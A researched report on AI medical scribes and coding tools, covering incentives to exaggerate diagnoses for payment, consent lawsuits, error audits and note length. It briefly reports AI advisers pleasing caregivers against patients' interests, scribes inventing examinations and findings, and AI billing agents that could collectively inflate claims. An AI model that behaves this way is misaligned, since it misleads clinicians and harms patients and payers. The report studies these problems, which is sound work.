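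With the invented rates used earlier for Medicare Advantage, heart failure adds 0.35 × $1,000 × 12 = $4,200 a year to the plan's income. Suppose the practice's contract gives it a tenth of this, so *g* is $420. Suppose also that the practice would count it as a $2,000 loss if a later clinician acted on the false entry, allowing for its concern for the patient, the work of undoing the mistake and the risk of a lawsuit. If the chance of that is 30 percent, *c* is $600 and the practice does better to tell the truth. If the chance is 10 percent, *c* is $200 and the practice does better to exaggerate. The break-even chance is 420 ÷ 2,000, or 21 percent.

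Now suppose the practice sends the payer a separate billing message that no clinician will see. The false diagnosis still earns $420, but it can no longer mislead clinicians, so *c* is zero and no longer deters the practice from reporting it.

But sharing the note can also make it dishonest. If *g* is larger than *c*, the practice writes "heart failure" whether or not the patient has it. A clinician who understands this will stop believing the entry, even for patients who do have heart failure. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because the presence of a second listener destroys honest communication with the first. In that case, separate messages would protect the clinical note, which is the main argument for separating it from the bill.

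Financial incentives to misreport can also partly offset each other. If a practice earns more per visit when diabetes is "not at goal" but also earns a bonus for keeping diabetes under control, it gains less from misreporting control in either direction than it would if only one payment existed.

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the theory on 48 Princeton students, who played the game for points worth a few cents each. In ten comparisons between two-listener games and the corresponding one-listener games, speakers always changed their behavior as predicted, becoming more or less truthful depending on how the second listener was expected to affect them. Listeners adjusted as predicted in eight. They tended to focus on their own relationship with the speaker and partly ignore the other listener, though this faded with practice. A doctor reading a colleague's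 note could easily make the same mistake. The doctor would have less chance to learn from it, because the students knew everyone's payoffs and a doctor usually doesn't know how much an entry affected payment.

The model's listeners act on what they believe, so they would ignore a billing message they had no reason to trust. An insurer, however, normally pays according to the code, so it would pay for the exaggeration until it audited the claim or changed its rules. Farrell and Gibbons notice a similar problem with company accounts, since a firm's tax bill depends directly on the profit it reports. Audits help because they add the risk of a penalty for lying, even when the lie does no harm to care.

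### When the restraint fails

A false diagnosis does almost no clinical harm when it wouldn't change what anyone does. A mother with slightly low hemoglobin the day before she goes home from a cesarean might get the same advice and iron tablets whether or not the note names acute posthemorrhagic anemia. But naming it can still raise the hospital's payment. Sharing the note with her next doctor therefore does little to discourage this exaggeration.

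The restraint also fails if nobody reads the entry, or if the harm falls on someone the writer doesn't care about. In the example, *c* includes only the harm that matters to the practice. If a doctor in another city orders a needless scan, the patient bears the risk and her insurer pays, while the practice may never hear of it. Software makes this worse. A vendor can see from billing data within weeks which wording raises payment, but it will rarely learn that a diagnosis misled someone two years later, so a product tuned on the data it has will reflect *g* but not *c*.

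A writer can also use ambiguous wording to serve both care and payment. When a hospital doctor writes "probable pneumonia" at discharge, the next doctor can see that the diagnosis is uncertain, but US coding rules require the coder to treat it as established. The phrase may honestly describe what the doctor thinks, but a writer who wanted to be paid for pneumonia without misleading a colleague would choose it too.

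### Rewarding what is easy to count

A health system can also distort notes without wanting anyone to exaggerate. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. With two tasks, the worker's pay might be:

pay = fixed sum + *a* × (measured result of task 1) + *b* × (measured result of task 2)

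If the employer can't measure the second task, it can't use *b* to reward it. Raising *a* then draws the worker's attention away from that task. The paper's example is a teacher who is paid based on test scores and stops teaching curiosity and clear writing to drill basic skills. The employer may do best to set *a* at zero and pay a fixed wage, even if test scores are an accurate measure and the teacher would respond strongly to a bonus.

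A health system can count RVUs, diagnoses per visit and denied claims every day, but it doesn't routinely count how often a night-shift doctor found the reason for a drug change in the note. A clinician with three minutes to review a draft can use them to answer prompts about missing diagnoses or to check the drug doses, and a productivity bonus rewards only answering the prompts. Ambience's performance-based contracts also set targets that a finance office can count.

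The theory depends on the tasks competing for the same attention, and here they don't always. "Stage 3a chronic kidney disease" helps both the coder and the next prescriber, and software can write detailed notes without fatigue. But the clinician's time for review and the reader's patience are limited. Developers face a similar problem when choosing between two versions of a scribe, because they can easily compare the visit levels each produces but not how well each version's notes serve a patient a year later.

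Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest weakening the reward for the measured task, restricting activities that compete with the unmeasured one, or giving the two kinds of task to different workers. A flat fee for the scribe would be one way to weaken the reward.

### What experiments with language models have tested

The most direct test would be to give a language model the same recorded visit three times, once each with instructions to write for the next clinician, to maximize payment, and to be accurate. Clinicians who didn't know the instructions could then check each note for false statements and slanted emphasis. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for notes or billing codes. This is surprising, because the experiment would be cheap to run and vendors already sell tools that take billing rules into account when drafting notes.

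Some studies come close to testing what a model does when someone asks it for revenue. *Large Language Models Improve Coding Accuracy and Reimbursement* gave models all the physician notes from stays in a neonatal intensive care unit, compared their diagnoses with human coders' and estimated the effect on DRG revenue. But it aimed only to measure accuracy and the revenue that might follow.

In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three commercial models wrote letters asking insurers to approve treatment in 45 scenarios that physicians had checked. The models scored above 97 percent on average, and the evaluation detected no clinical hallucinations. So a model can argue one side's case without inventing facts, at least when the scenario supplies good ones, but it can still leave out facts that weaken the case.

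*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) gives more reason for concern. It examines AI advisers talking to a caregiver about someone else's treatment. The study kept the patient's facts fixed and varied the caregiver's personality and preferences across 13 combinations. It looked for cases where the adviser went along with the caregiver against the patient's interests, and also found that models often went ahead without asking what the patient wanted. A scribe is in a similar position, because the clinician or health system configures it and the patient bears many of the consequences. Whether the same weakness appears in notes is still a guess.

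Other work models the payment system as a whole. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) simulates providers who adapt their coding to the payment rules. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes how AI agents at many providers could learn the same billing habit and raise claims together, while insurers' agents learn to deny them. However, its evidence comes from financial markets.

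### What honesty toward the patient requires

Jose Saucedo, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, says he learned from reading his clinical notes that a clinic had recorded his July 2025 appointment. He sued in San Diego County Superior Court that November, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, and wants to represent other patients in a class action. The complaint alleges that Sharp used Abridge's software to record whole consultations and send the recordings to Abridge without permission. In California, recording a confidential conversation requires the consent of everyone in it.

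The suit also alleges that Sharp's notes documented consent that patients had never given, according to KPBS's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025). ArcaMax reports that the suit cites a state law allowing damages of $5,000 per violation, and that Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation. No ruling or settlement appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so these remain allegations.

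If they are true, the two-audience model helps to explain how a false sentence about consent could go unnoticed. The sentence protects the health system, and a template can add it to every note. No later doctor would choose a different treatment because of it, so no doctor had reason to notice that it was false. The patient was the one reader who knew what had happened in the room, and he found the sentence only because he could read his record.

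Patients of two other California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, filed a similar federal suit on April 8, 2026, TechTarget reports. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that the systems used Abridge without meaningful, informed consent. Asking patients for consent first is clearly practical, since UC San Diego Health and Kaiser both require it, according to JAM'N 95.7's *A.I. In The Exam Room?* (2026). Consent matters even more in therapy, and Kaiser's rollout of Abridge included mental health providers. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) describes privacy concerns among patients and practitioners.

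Consent to a recording also depends on what the patient thinks the recording is for. Dai and colleagues recommend telling patients that an AI assistant records the visit to help document it, and that the clinician reviews and controls the note. That description is accurate for a scribe that only drafts notes, but if the scribe also suggests billing codes, it omits a purpose that could affect the patient's bill and diagnoses. One more sentence would disclose this: "The software also suggests billing codes, and your insurer may see the diagnoses." Most patients probably know that doctors bill from their notes, but they have less reason to expect that the software recording the visit is also used to identify billable conditions.

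*Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) raises the further problem of companies using recordings to train or sell new AI products. A patient who agrees to be recorded so that the doctor can write a note has not obviously agreed to these other uses.

Diagnoses last longer than any of these conversations. Once "heart failure" is in the woman's record, other doctors may copy it, a life insurer may ask about it, and software can now spread it. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had a language model rewrite a passage in the records of each of 300 hospital admissions. They then made a second version of each that differed only by mentioning an extra diagnosis as an unconfirmed possibility. Other models summarized the hospital stays from these records.

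The main model tested included the added diagnosis in its summary in 24.6 percent of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1 percent when it doesn't. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5 to 31.2 percent. Summaries that included the diagnosis nearly always described it as possible rather than confirmed. Standard measures of overall summary quality didn't detect the problem.

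A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. The model repeated seven of those, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. These numbers are small, the experimenters planted the diagnoses in records that predate AI scribes, and no one told the models to maximize payment. But the experiment shows how a doubtful diagnosis that no clinician read can reappear in a summary that the next clinician relies on.

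## How accurate are AI-drafted notes and AI-suggested codes?

Published error rates for AI-drafted notes range from about 1 percent to almost 100 percent. Much of this variation arises because researchers define errors differently, and because some count sentences with errors while others count notes with at least one error. Evidence on AI-suggested billing codes is more limited, and very little of it shows whether mistakes tend to raise or lower the bill.

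### What counts as an error

The table uses variations on the diabetes visit to show the main kinds of error in a draft.

| Error | Example | How researchers look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "Foot exam normal," when nobody examined her feet | Search the transcript for support for each statement |
| Omission | The advice to stop ibuprofen is missing | List what the conversation established, then look for each item in the note |
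| Wrong attribution | Her brother's heart attack appears in her own history | Check who said it, and about whom |
| Lost negation | "Reports chest pain," when she said she had none | Compare what the speaker affirmed or denied with the note |
| Unwarranted certainty | "Has kidney disease," when the doctor called it possible | Compare words such as "possible" and "planned" in the two texts |

One wrong word can cause harm. Topaz and colleagues describe an older speech-recognition system that wrote "no vascular flow" instead of "normal vascular flow," which led to an unnecessary procedure.

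Omissions are the hardest errors to measure, because someone has to decide what belonged in the note. Software also struggles to detect them. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), language models compared notes with their transcripts. The models could usually tell a clean note from one with added or altered content, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but they scored only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

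The error rate can be much higher when measured per note than per sentence. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study in which doctors found invented content in 1.47 percent of 12,999 note sentences. If a note has 30 sentences and such errors fall at random, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36 percent. A vendor and a critic could therefore truthfully quote very different error rates for the same notes.

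An easier method is to compare the draft with the note the clinician signed and count every change as a correction. This hides any error the clinician missed. If the draft doubles the metformin dose and the doctor doesn't notice, the wrong dose is in both versions and the comparison scores it as correct. The method can also count errors the scribe didn't make, for instance when the doctor adds a lab result that nobody mentioned aloud. Its worst flaw is that the software appears more accurate when clinicians review its drafts less carefully. Checking the draft against the recording avoids this problem, but some tools don't keep recordings or transcripts, according to GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office.

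### Three scribes on the same 142 consultations

The most detailed public count comes from Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Fifty-seven were recorded British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated American office visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. One product, Scribe A, wrote two notes for each consultation, using different templates, and the three products produced 565 notes in total.

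Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked these candidates against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible. A candidate counted as an error if both models upheld it, or if they disagreed and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld it. This left 618 candidates, which represent roughly 265 distinct errors because several searches often found the same mistake.

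By this definition, 31.3 percent of the notes contained at least one error (95 percent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6).

| Product | Notes | Verified findings per note | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe A | 282 | 0.45 | 21.3% (16.0–27.0) |
| Scribe B | 141 | 1.53 | 40.4% (32.6–48.9) |
| Scribe C | 142 | 1.94 | 42.3% (33.8–50.0) |

These figures don't rank the products fairly. Scribe A received written transcripts, while B and C processed audio, so A could not make speech-recognition errors. The order of B and C also reversed when the researchers applied a looser standard.

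Wrong details, such as an incorrect dose or date, made up 33.5 percent of the findings, additions 29.3 percent and omissions 23.1 percent. Another 7.4 percent were irrelevant or misplaced text, and the rest fitted no category. Under a grading rubric, 476 of 617 findings counted as likely to affect clinical decisions or safety. The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One note listed paracetamol at half the prescribed dose. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Scribes B and C both documented physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

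Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had upheld. A physician author agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be errors. Either the models were too strict and rejected real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged.

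Fox and colleagues tested the effect of strictness by re-reviewing the candidate errors from 115 of the notes. Under the original procedure, 27.8 percent of these notes had an error. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, under the same strict instruction, the figure was 54.8 percent. When Claude Opus 5 was instead told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it was 96.5 percent. "One in three" is therefore best read as the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute, since most of the others also had something a picky reviewer would change.

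The scribes had no patient records to draw on, and they often invented a name or sex that an integrated product could have looked up. Leaving out those errors and invented dates lowers the rate to 24.8 percent. None of the consultations came from live clinical work, and the census did not measure which errors a signing clinician would have caught. Composo, which produced the study, builds evaluation tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has released its prompts and all 618 findings for others to check.

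Other audits also find frequent errors. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians at UC Davis Health rate 356 drafts from their own visits in the summer of 2024. The physicians found accidental omissions in 18 percent of drafts, close to the 15.4 percent of notes with an omission in the census. They found invented content in 11.5 percent and errors that could cause serious harm in 5.3 percent. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that health officials in Ontario tested 20 vendors' scribes and found at least one problem with each, including invented content from nine of them. These results show how widespread problems were among products available by summer 2025, but not how often each product made mistakes.

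Clinicians make mistakes in their own notes too, and the census has no human-written notes for comparison. In a study from the US veterans' health system, AI notes scored lower than human notes in every domain, according to The Hospitalist. The gap was widest for a case of acute back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes averaged 20.3. The study used only five standardized cases, and people who know they are being tested may write more carefully than they do at the end of a long clinic. Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's own evaluation, which found invented content in 31 percent of its AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes on the same visits.

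### Interpreters, relatives and other languages

When a patient and a doctor speak through an interpreter, an AI scribe records both the original speech and the interpretation. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five visits in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes, 10 in interpreting the patient and 10 in interpreting the clinician. One scribe repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes (8 in interpreting the patient and 3 in interpreting the clinician), and the other repeated 12 (10 and 2).

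In one scene, the patient said in Spanish that he didn't hear well and had ringing in one ear, but the interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One scribe wrote that he had "no other hearing problems." In another scene, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter asked only about the blood. Both scribes recorded that the patient denied black stools, although the interpreter had never asked him about them. Rabotin and colleagues counted such cases as repeated interpreter errors. Counting them differently would lower the totals to 9 and 11.

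A clinician who doesn't speak Spanish can't catch these errors from memory, because the note matches what the interpreter said. Software that understands both languages could in principle catch them. One of the scribes twice included a detail that the interpreter had left out: a wheeze and a yellow crust on a rash.

In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38 percent of 141 British general practitioners who used scribes said they saw more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. In India, family members often speak for the patient, people mix languages within a sentence, and a consultation in a busy public clinic may last two minutes. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, found no large public set of real consultations for testing scribes under these conditions. Even in English, speech recognition makes more mistakes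 with Black patients than with white ones, as Topaz and colleagues point out, so an average error rate can hide worse notes for some groups.

### What clinicians change and what they miss

Most clinicians edit their drafts, but how much they change varies widely. The physicians at UC Davis changed a median of 9 percent of the words, with individual averages from 1.9 to 69.3 percent, and left 14.9 percent of the notes untouched. In the British survey, 41 percent of users said they corrected nearly every note, and 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or fewer. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians who faced more scrutiny over billing and malpractice put more effort into corrections.

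Many of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes concern facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Forty percent of the passages involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3 percent symptoms, 27.3 percent medication and 25.9 percent diagnoses, with some passages counted more than once. In a typical change, a clinician replaced "epilepsy" with "refractory focal epilepsy." Only 4.1 percent changed how certain a statement sounded.

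Those few edits matter because the difference between "pneumonia" and "likely pneumonia" can affect both treatment and payment. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections for 536 hedging terms, such as "likely" and "maybe." In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections went from no hedging to some, and 3,135 went from some to none. Where the rewording involved terms that signal higher or lower certainty, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain.

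Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts more tentative, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The reworded passages also grew longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, and longer text has more room for hedges. Dividing the hedges by the words gives about 2.9 per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after. The list of terms has 386 that signal uncertainty and 46 that signal certainty, so adding almost any text will tend to push the score toward uncertainty. The comparison also leaves out the 216,199 sentences that clinicians deleted outright. The clearest sign of caution is the most common single swap, from "likely" to "possibly," but it occurred only 71 times.

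Edit counts are a poor measure of what clinicians miss. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that the published evidence doesn't establish whether reviewers are competent at catching a scribe's errors, or whether they review the drafts at all. In one vendor's study, cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2 percent of the vendor's AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent. The clinicians may have missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, or the software may have flagged things that didn't matter.

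The literature review *For the record* reports that reviewing notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. But speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, whereas an examination invented by an AI scribe reads like a real one. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a test of g-AMIE, an experimental AI that interviews patients and drafts notes. Physicians often edited the notes, but an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care they described.

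We don't yet know whether clinicians check drafts less carefully after months of mostly good ones. People tend to trust automated systems too much, which is called automation bias. Australia's national commission on safety in health care has warned that this bias affects clinicians who use AI scribes, according to Medical Economics (2026). To find out whether checking declines, researchers would have to plant known errors in drafts and follow the same clinicians over time.

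### How accurate the suggested codes are

In 2024, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, gave several language models descriptions of medical codes and asked them to recall the codes. No model got half of them right. In the group's later work, the model first described the diagnosis in plain language and then chose from a list of real examples. On 500 emergency visits, the model did as well as humans or better, according to Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*.

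Whole hospital stays are harder to code, because the record is long and the coder has to decide which of many conditions to report. *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works* (Krishnan, 2026) describes two benchmarks from the testing company Vals AI. The top score was 88 percent for writing notes from conversations and 56 percent for assigning diagnosis codes to 2,755 patient records that certified coders had annotated. Most models scored between 49 and 53 percent on the coding benchmark. These results date from February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

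Training a model specifically for coding makes its suggested codes more accurate. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) measured a version of Llama 3 by its F1 score, which is high only if most of the suggested codes are right and the model finds most of the codes it should. On CPT codes, training raised the score from 0.19 to 0.74. On diagnoses, the score was 0.86 for the broad category but 0.63 for the exact code with its supporting evidence. The exact code matters because codes in one category can differ by a complication, as E11.9 and E11.22 do in the diabetes example. The test notes were synthetic, and real charts may well be messier.

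Vendors report much higher accuracy. GAO cites one developer's figure of more than 95 percent at a five-hospital health system, but it also found few independent studies of these tools. A vendor's figure may cover simpler cases than the Vals AI test, or it may count a code as correct if a coder left it unchanged, which would hide errors just as comparing a draft with the signed note does. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), which used hospital notes, calls for a human expert to review every code before use.

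Human coders are also an imperfect standard. Krishnan doesn't report how often two certified coders would choose the same codes for the same stay. A model that scored 56 would be far behind if coders agreed on 95 percent of codes, but if they agreed on only 65 percent, much of its apparent error would be ordinary disagreement, and no model could score much above 65 against a single coder's answers. Medicare's audits, which estimate that incorrect coding accounts for about 5 percent of the money paid for E/M visits, give only a rough idea of how well the current system does.

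A useful test of visit-level coding would give a tool and several coders the same notes and report how often each chose 99213 or 99214, rather than only an overall score on CPT codes. It would also need recordings of the visits to check that the notes describe what happened.

### Do the errors favor higher payment?

An accuracy rate doesn't measure how much a tool's coding errors change what a practice is paid. Suppose a tool codes 100 visits with 80 percent accuracy, and all 20 errors confuse 99213 with 99214. If 10 of those codes are too high and 10 too low, the overpayments and underpayments cancel out. If 18 are too high and 2 too low, the practice collects about $647 too much at Medicare's 2026 prices.

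None of the note audits reports errors this way. Fox et al. and Taylor et al. graded the potential for clinical harm, and Ontario's testers looked for inaccurate or incomplete content. Krishnan reports a single accuracy score for codes. GAO says only that mistakes could lead insurers to pay too much or too little. The neonatal intensive care study did estimate the effect of its models' diagnoses on revenue, but it covered only one kind of hospital stay.

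The payment rules do allow a rough sorting of the census's errors by their likely effect on a US office visit.

| Group of errors in the census | Findings | Likely effect on payment |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | Usually none; lower if the note leaves out a prescription decision |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | None |
| Stated diagnosis missing | 53 | Lower, if the visit level or risk score depends on it |
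| Examination invented after a phone call | 42 | None on the visit level since 2021 |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | None on the visit level, because an order counts; higher if someone bills for the test |

Most of these errors would not change the price of the visit, and the largest group that probably would, the 53 missing diagnoses, would lower it. But all 53 came from Scribe A, so they may reflect one product's format. Whether an error raises or lowers the price also depends on what the insurer pays for. An invented examination, for example, could have raised the visit level under the old bullet-counting rules.

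Evidence from depression care also points toward lower payment. AI-written notes of adults' annual visits recorded more psychiatric symptoms than human-written notes, but clinicians who used AI scribes were less likely to diagnose or treat depression, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment*. These findings don't establish whether those patients had depression.

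In outpatient care, by contrast, unwarranted certainty can increase payment. US rules don't let an outpatient coder report a diagnosis that the note calls "likely" or "possible," so a draft that drops the word makes an uncertain diagnosis billable. Among the errors physicians at UC Davis reported was a draft that wrongly said the patient had diabetes, which could have raised a Medicare Advantage plan's income if the doctor had signed it. The hedging study is consistent with this pattern, since slightly more of the edits reduced certainty than increased it. However, it didn't track which edits involved diagnoses or what happened to the codes.

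## Do AI scribes make notes longer, and does the length harm care?

American clinical notes were long and repetitive well before AI scribes arrived. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) covers 2.7 million office-visit notes written at Oregon Health & Science University between 2009 and 2018. Over that period, the median note grew from 401 words to 642. Redundancy, the share of a note's words that also appeared in the same order in the author's previous note on that patient, rose from 47.9 to 58.8 percent.

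Multiplying these medians suggests that a typical note had about 192 repeated words and 209 new ones in 2009, and about 377 repeated and 265 new ones in 2018. Repetition therefore made up about three-quarters of the growth. This estimate is rough because redundancy can only be calculated for follow-up notes.

Electronic records make it easy for a doctor to copy the last visit's note and change two lines, or to open a template that fills in the medication list, recent lab results and a normal physical examination. In 2018, clinicians typed only 29.4 percent of the average note in Oregon, while templates supplied 55.9 percent and copying 14.7 percent. In a separate study of more than 26,000 notes, physicians entered 18 percent of the text themselves, according to *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, an article for neurologists.

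The same article attributes long notes to payment rules, which from 1995 rewarded doctors for documenting more items. The Oregon data fit that explanation, since notes for level 4 visits were 27.9 percent longer than those for level 3, though more complicated patients also need longer notes. But billing can't fully explain note length. Residents and fellows wrote notes 26.3 percent longer than other clinicians' after adjustment for visit level, and clinicians who joined the institution later wrote longer notes than those who joined earlier. Many American doctors learned that "if it wasn't documented, it wasn't done," and habit, training and fear of lawsuits probably matter too.

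### After Medicare stopped counting items

The 2021 change to office-visit billing removed one reason for long notes, but the large studies of its effects measured documentation time rather than note length. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use* followed 18,392 physicians. By the last period studied, documentation time per visit had fallen by 16.2 seconds in internal medicine and 6.6 seconds in orthopedics, though it had already been falling slightly before the change. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* describes the reductions in national data as small, but suggests that doctors may have used the saved time to write more useful notes.

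The time spent writing a note is a poor measure of its length. A template can add a page in a second, so removing that page would save almost no time.

Old templates may be one reason notes didn't shrink much. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, an ethnographic study, a surgeon described building templates to include the required number of examined body systems. Such a template keeps producing the same text until someone rewrites it. Notes can also grow because staff believe billing rules require more than they do. Another surgeon in the study said the hospital's coders insisted on details about removing dead tissue that the surgeon was "pretty sure" no rule required.

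### What scribes do to length

The clearest measurement of an increase in note length comes from Sutter Health in California. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* compared 92 clinicians' records from the three months before they got a scribe with those from the three months after. The average progress note grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, or 4.9 percent. In primary care it grew from 5,035 to 5,383, or 6.9 percent. Time spent on notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment. These averages had no comparison group, so other changes during those months could have contributed.

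In Stanford's emergency department, notes averaged 9,442 characters when clinicians used an AI scribe and 11,087 when they did not. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* covers 100 clinicians, who chose at each visit whether to use the scribe. Adjusting for the patient's age, urgency and number of diagnoses, and for differences between clinicians, reduced the gap to 690 characters (95 percent confidence interval 273 to 1,107). More than half of the raw difference therefore seems to come from which clinicians used the scribe and for which patients, and the adjustment may not have removed all of this bias.

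Both results could be right. Emergency notes at Stanford were much longer to begin with, and a scribe may replace some of the text that clinicians would otherwise have pulled from a template. A doctor who used to type a few lines had no comparable text for a scribe to replace. Human scribes have lengthened notes too, as TechTarget points out in its coverage of a pilot study that linked ambient scribes to longer notes.

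Notes written with a scribe also contain text from other sources. In *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging*, a randomized trial, 25 clinicians were asked to use DAX with a standard template. Among the seven who used it most, the software wrote a median of 50 percent of the characters in notes on visits for a specific problem. The rest came from typing, templates or other parts of the record.

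Clinician review does not reliably make a draft shorter. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* examined 248 notes and found that the median length rose from 168 words in the drafts to 203 in the final versions. Clinicians added a median of 50 words per note, some of which were surely needed, and deleted nothing from at least half of the notes.

None of these studies reports how much of the text repeated earlier notes. This matters more than length, because a scribe that replaced 300 copied words with 350 new ones could make a note both longer and better. The Oregon method would not measure repetition reliably because it compares word sequences. If a scribe writes "denies chest pain" in March and "no pain in the chest" in June, the method would count some of the second phrase as new, though the reader learns nothing new. Researchers would need to compare the meaning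 of the notes, perhaps by adapting the approach in *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*.

### From a longer note to a worse decision

A long note could harm a patient if the next clinician doesn't have time to read it, misses something important and makes the wrong decision. A lack of time is plausible, because outpatient clinicians already spend up to about 80 minutes a day reviewing charts, according to *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*.

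However, the extra reading time at Sutter would be small. The additional 278 characters are about 46 words, which take roughly 12 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The note's author saves 54 seconds per appointment, so colleagues would have to read the whole note about five times to lose as much time. Few of them will read the whole note. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* reports that clinicians reviewing old notes prefer to go to the assessment and plan. Extra detail in the history may therefore hinder readers little, but a padded or vague plan would hinder them more.

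Long notes can hide information. In the surgical study, an observer asked a resident about a feeding tube that the team had already removed. The resident had recorded the removal but had to scroll down the note to show where. A doctor surveyed for *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives* complained that copying had replaced clinical reasoning and that relevant notes were hard to find "among the many."

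Evidence that longer notes change treatment is weaker. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* cites reports linking bloated records to safety hazards and to delayed or incorrect decisions, but that review predates ambient scribes. Rule and colleagues didn't examine patient outcomes, and say that doing so would take an experiment. A useful experiment would give some clinicians a long note and others a short note on the same case, hide the same important finding in both, and compare how often each group acts on it.

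Copied text may do more harm than length. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* examined notes from a medical intensive care unit, where residents' notes had a median length of 10,690 characters, or about three and a half pages per patient per day, compared with 1,922 characters for senior doctors' notes. A note's length wasn't associated with its total number of errors, but notes with a higher share of copied text tended to have more errors of timing, such as presenting old information as current. The correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but it suggests that a scribe could reduce these errors if its drafts replaced copied text.

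The last worry is that other AI tools will reuse whatever is in the note. Liu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, found that doubtful diagnoses planted in a record could reappear in AI summaries. It didn't test whether longer records make this more likely. Summaries might also solve the length problem by showing readers only what they need, and some health systems already use them. The encounter-summary study evaluated its tool by time and clinicians' feedback, which would not necessarily reveal errors in the summaries.

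### The case for more detail

Some of the added text is information that clinicians used to leave out. One clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* said the AI captured many details they might have forgotten. Another shortened the AI's patient histories but would rather remove extra information than overlook something important. That preference makes sense for the clinician who saw the patient and can tell which details are extra, but it is less helpful to a colleague if the clinician doesn't remove them.

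*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared about 20,000 notes from visits with an AI scribe, a human scribe or no scribe. As mentioned earlier, the AI notes recorded more psychiatric symptoms. Patients in all the groups had the same average score on a depression questionnaire, so the extra symptoms probably reflect fuller recording rather than sicker patients. The fuller recording is a benefit, but it didn't lead to more diagnosis or treatment.

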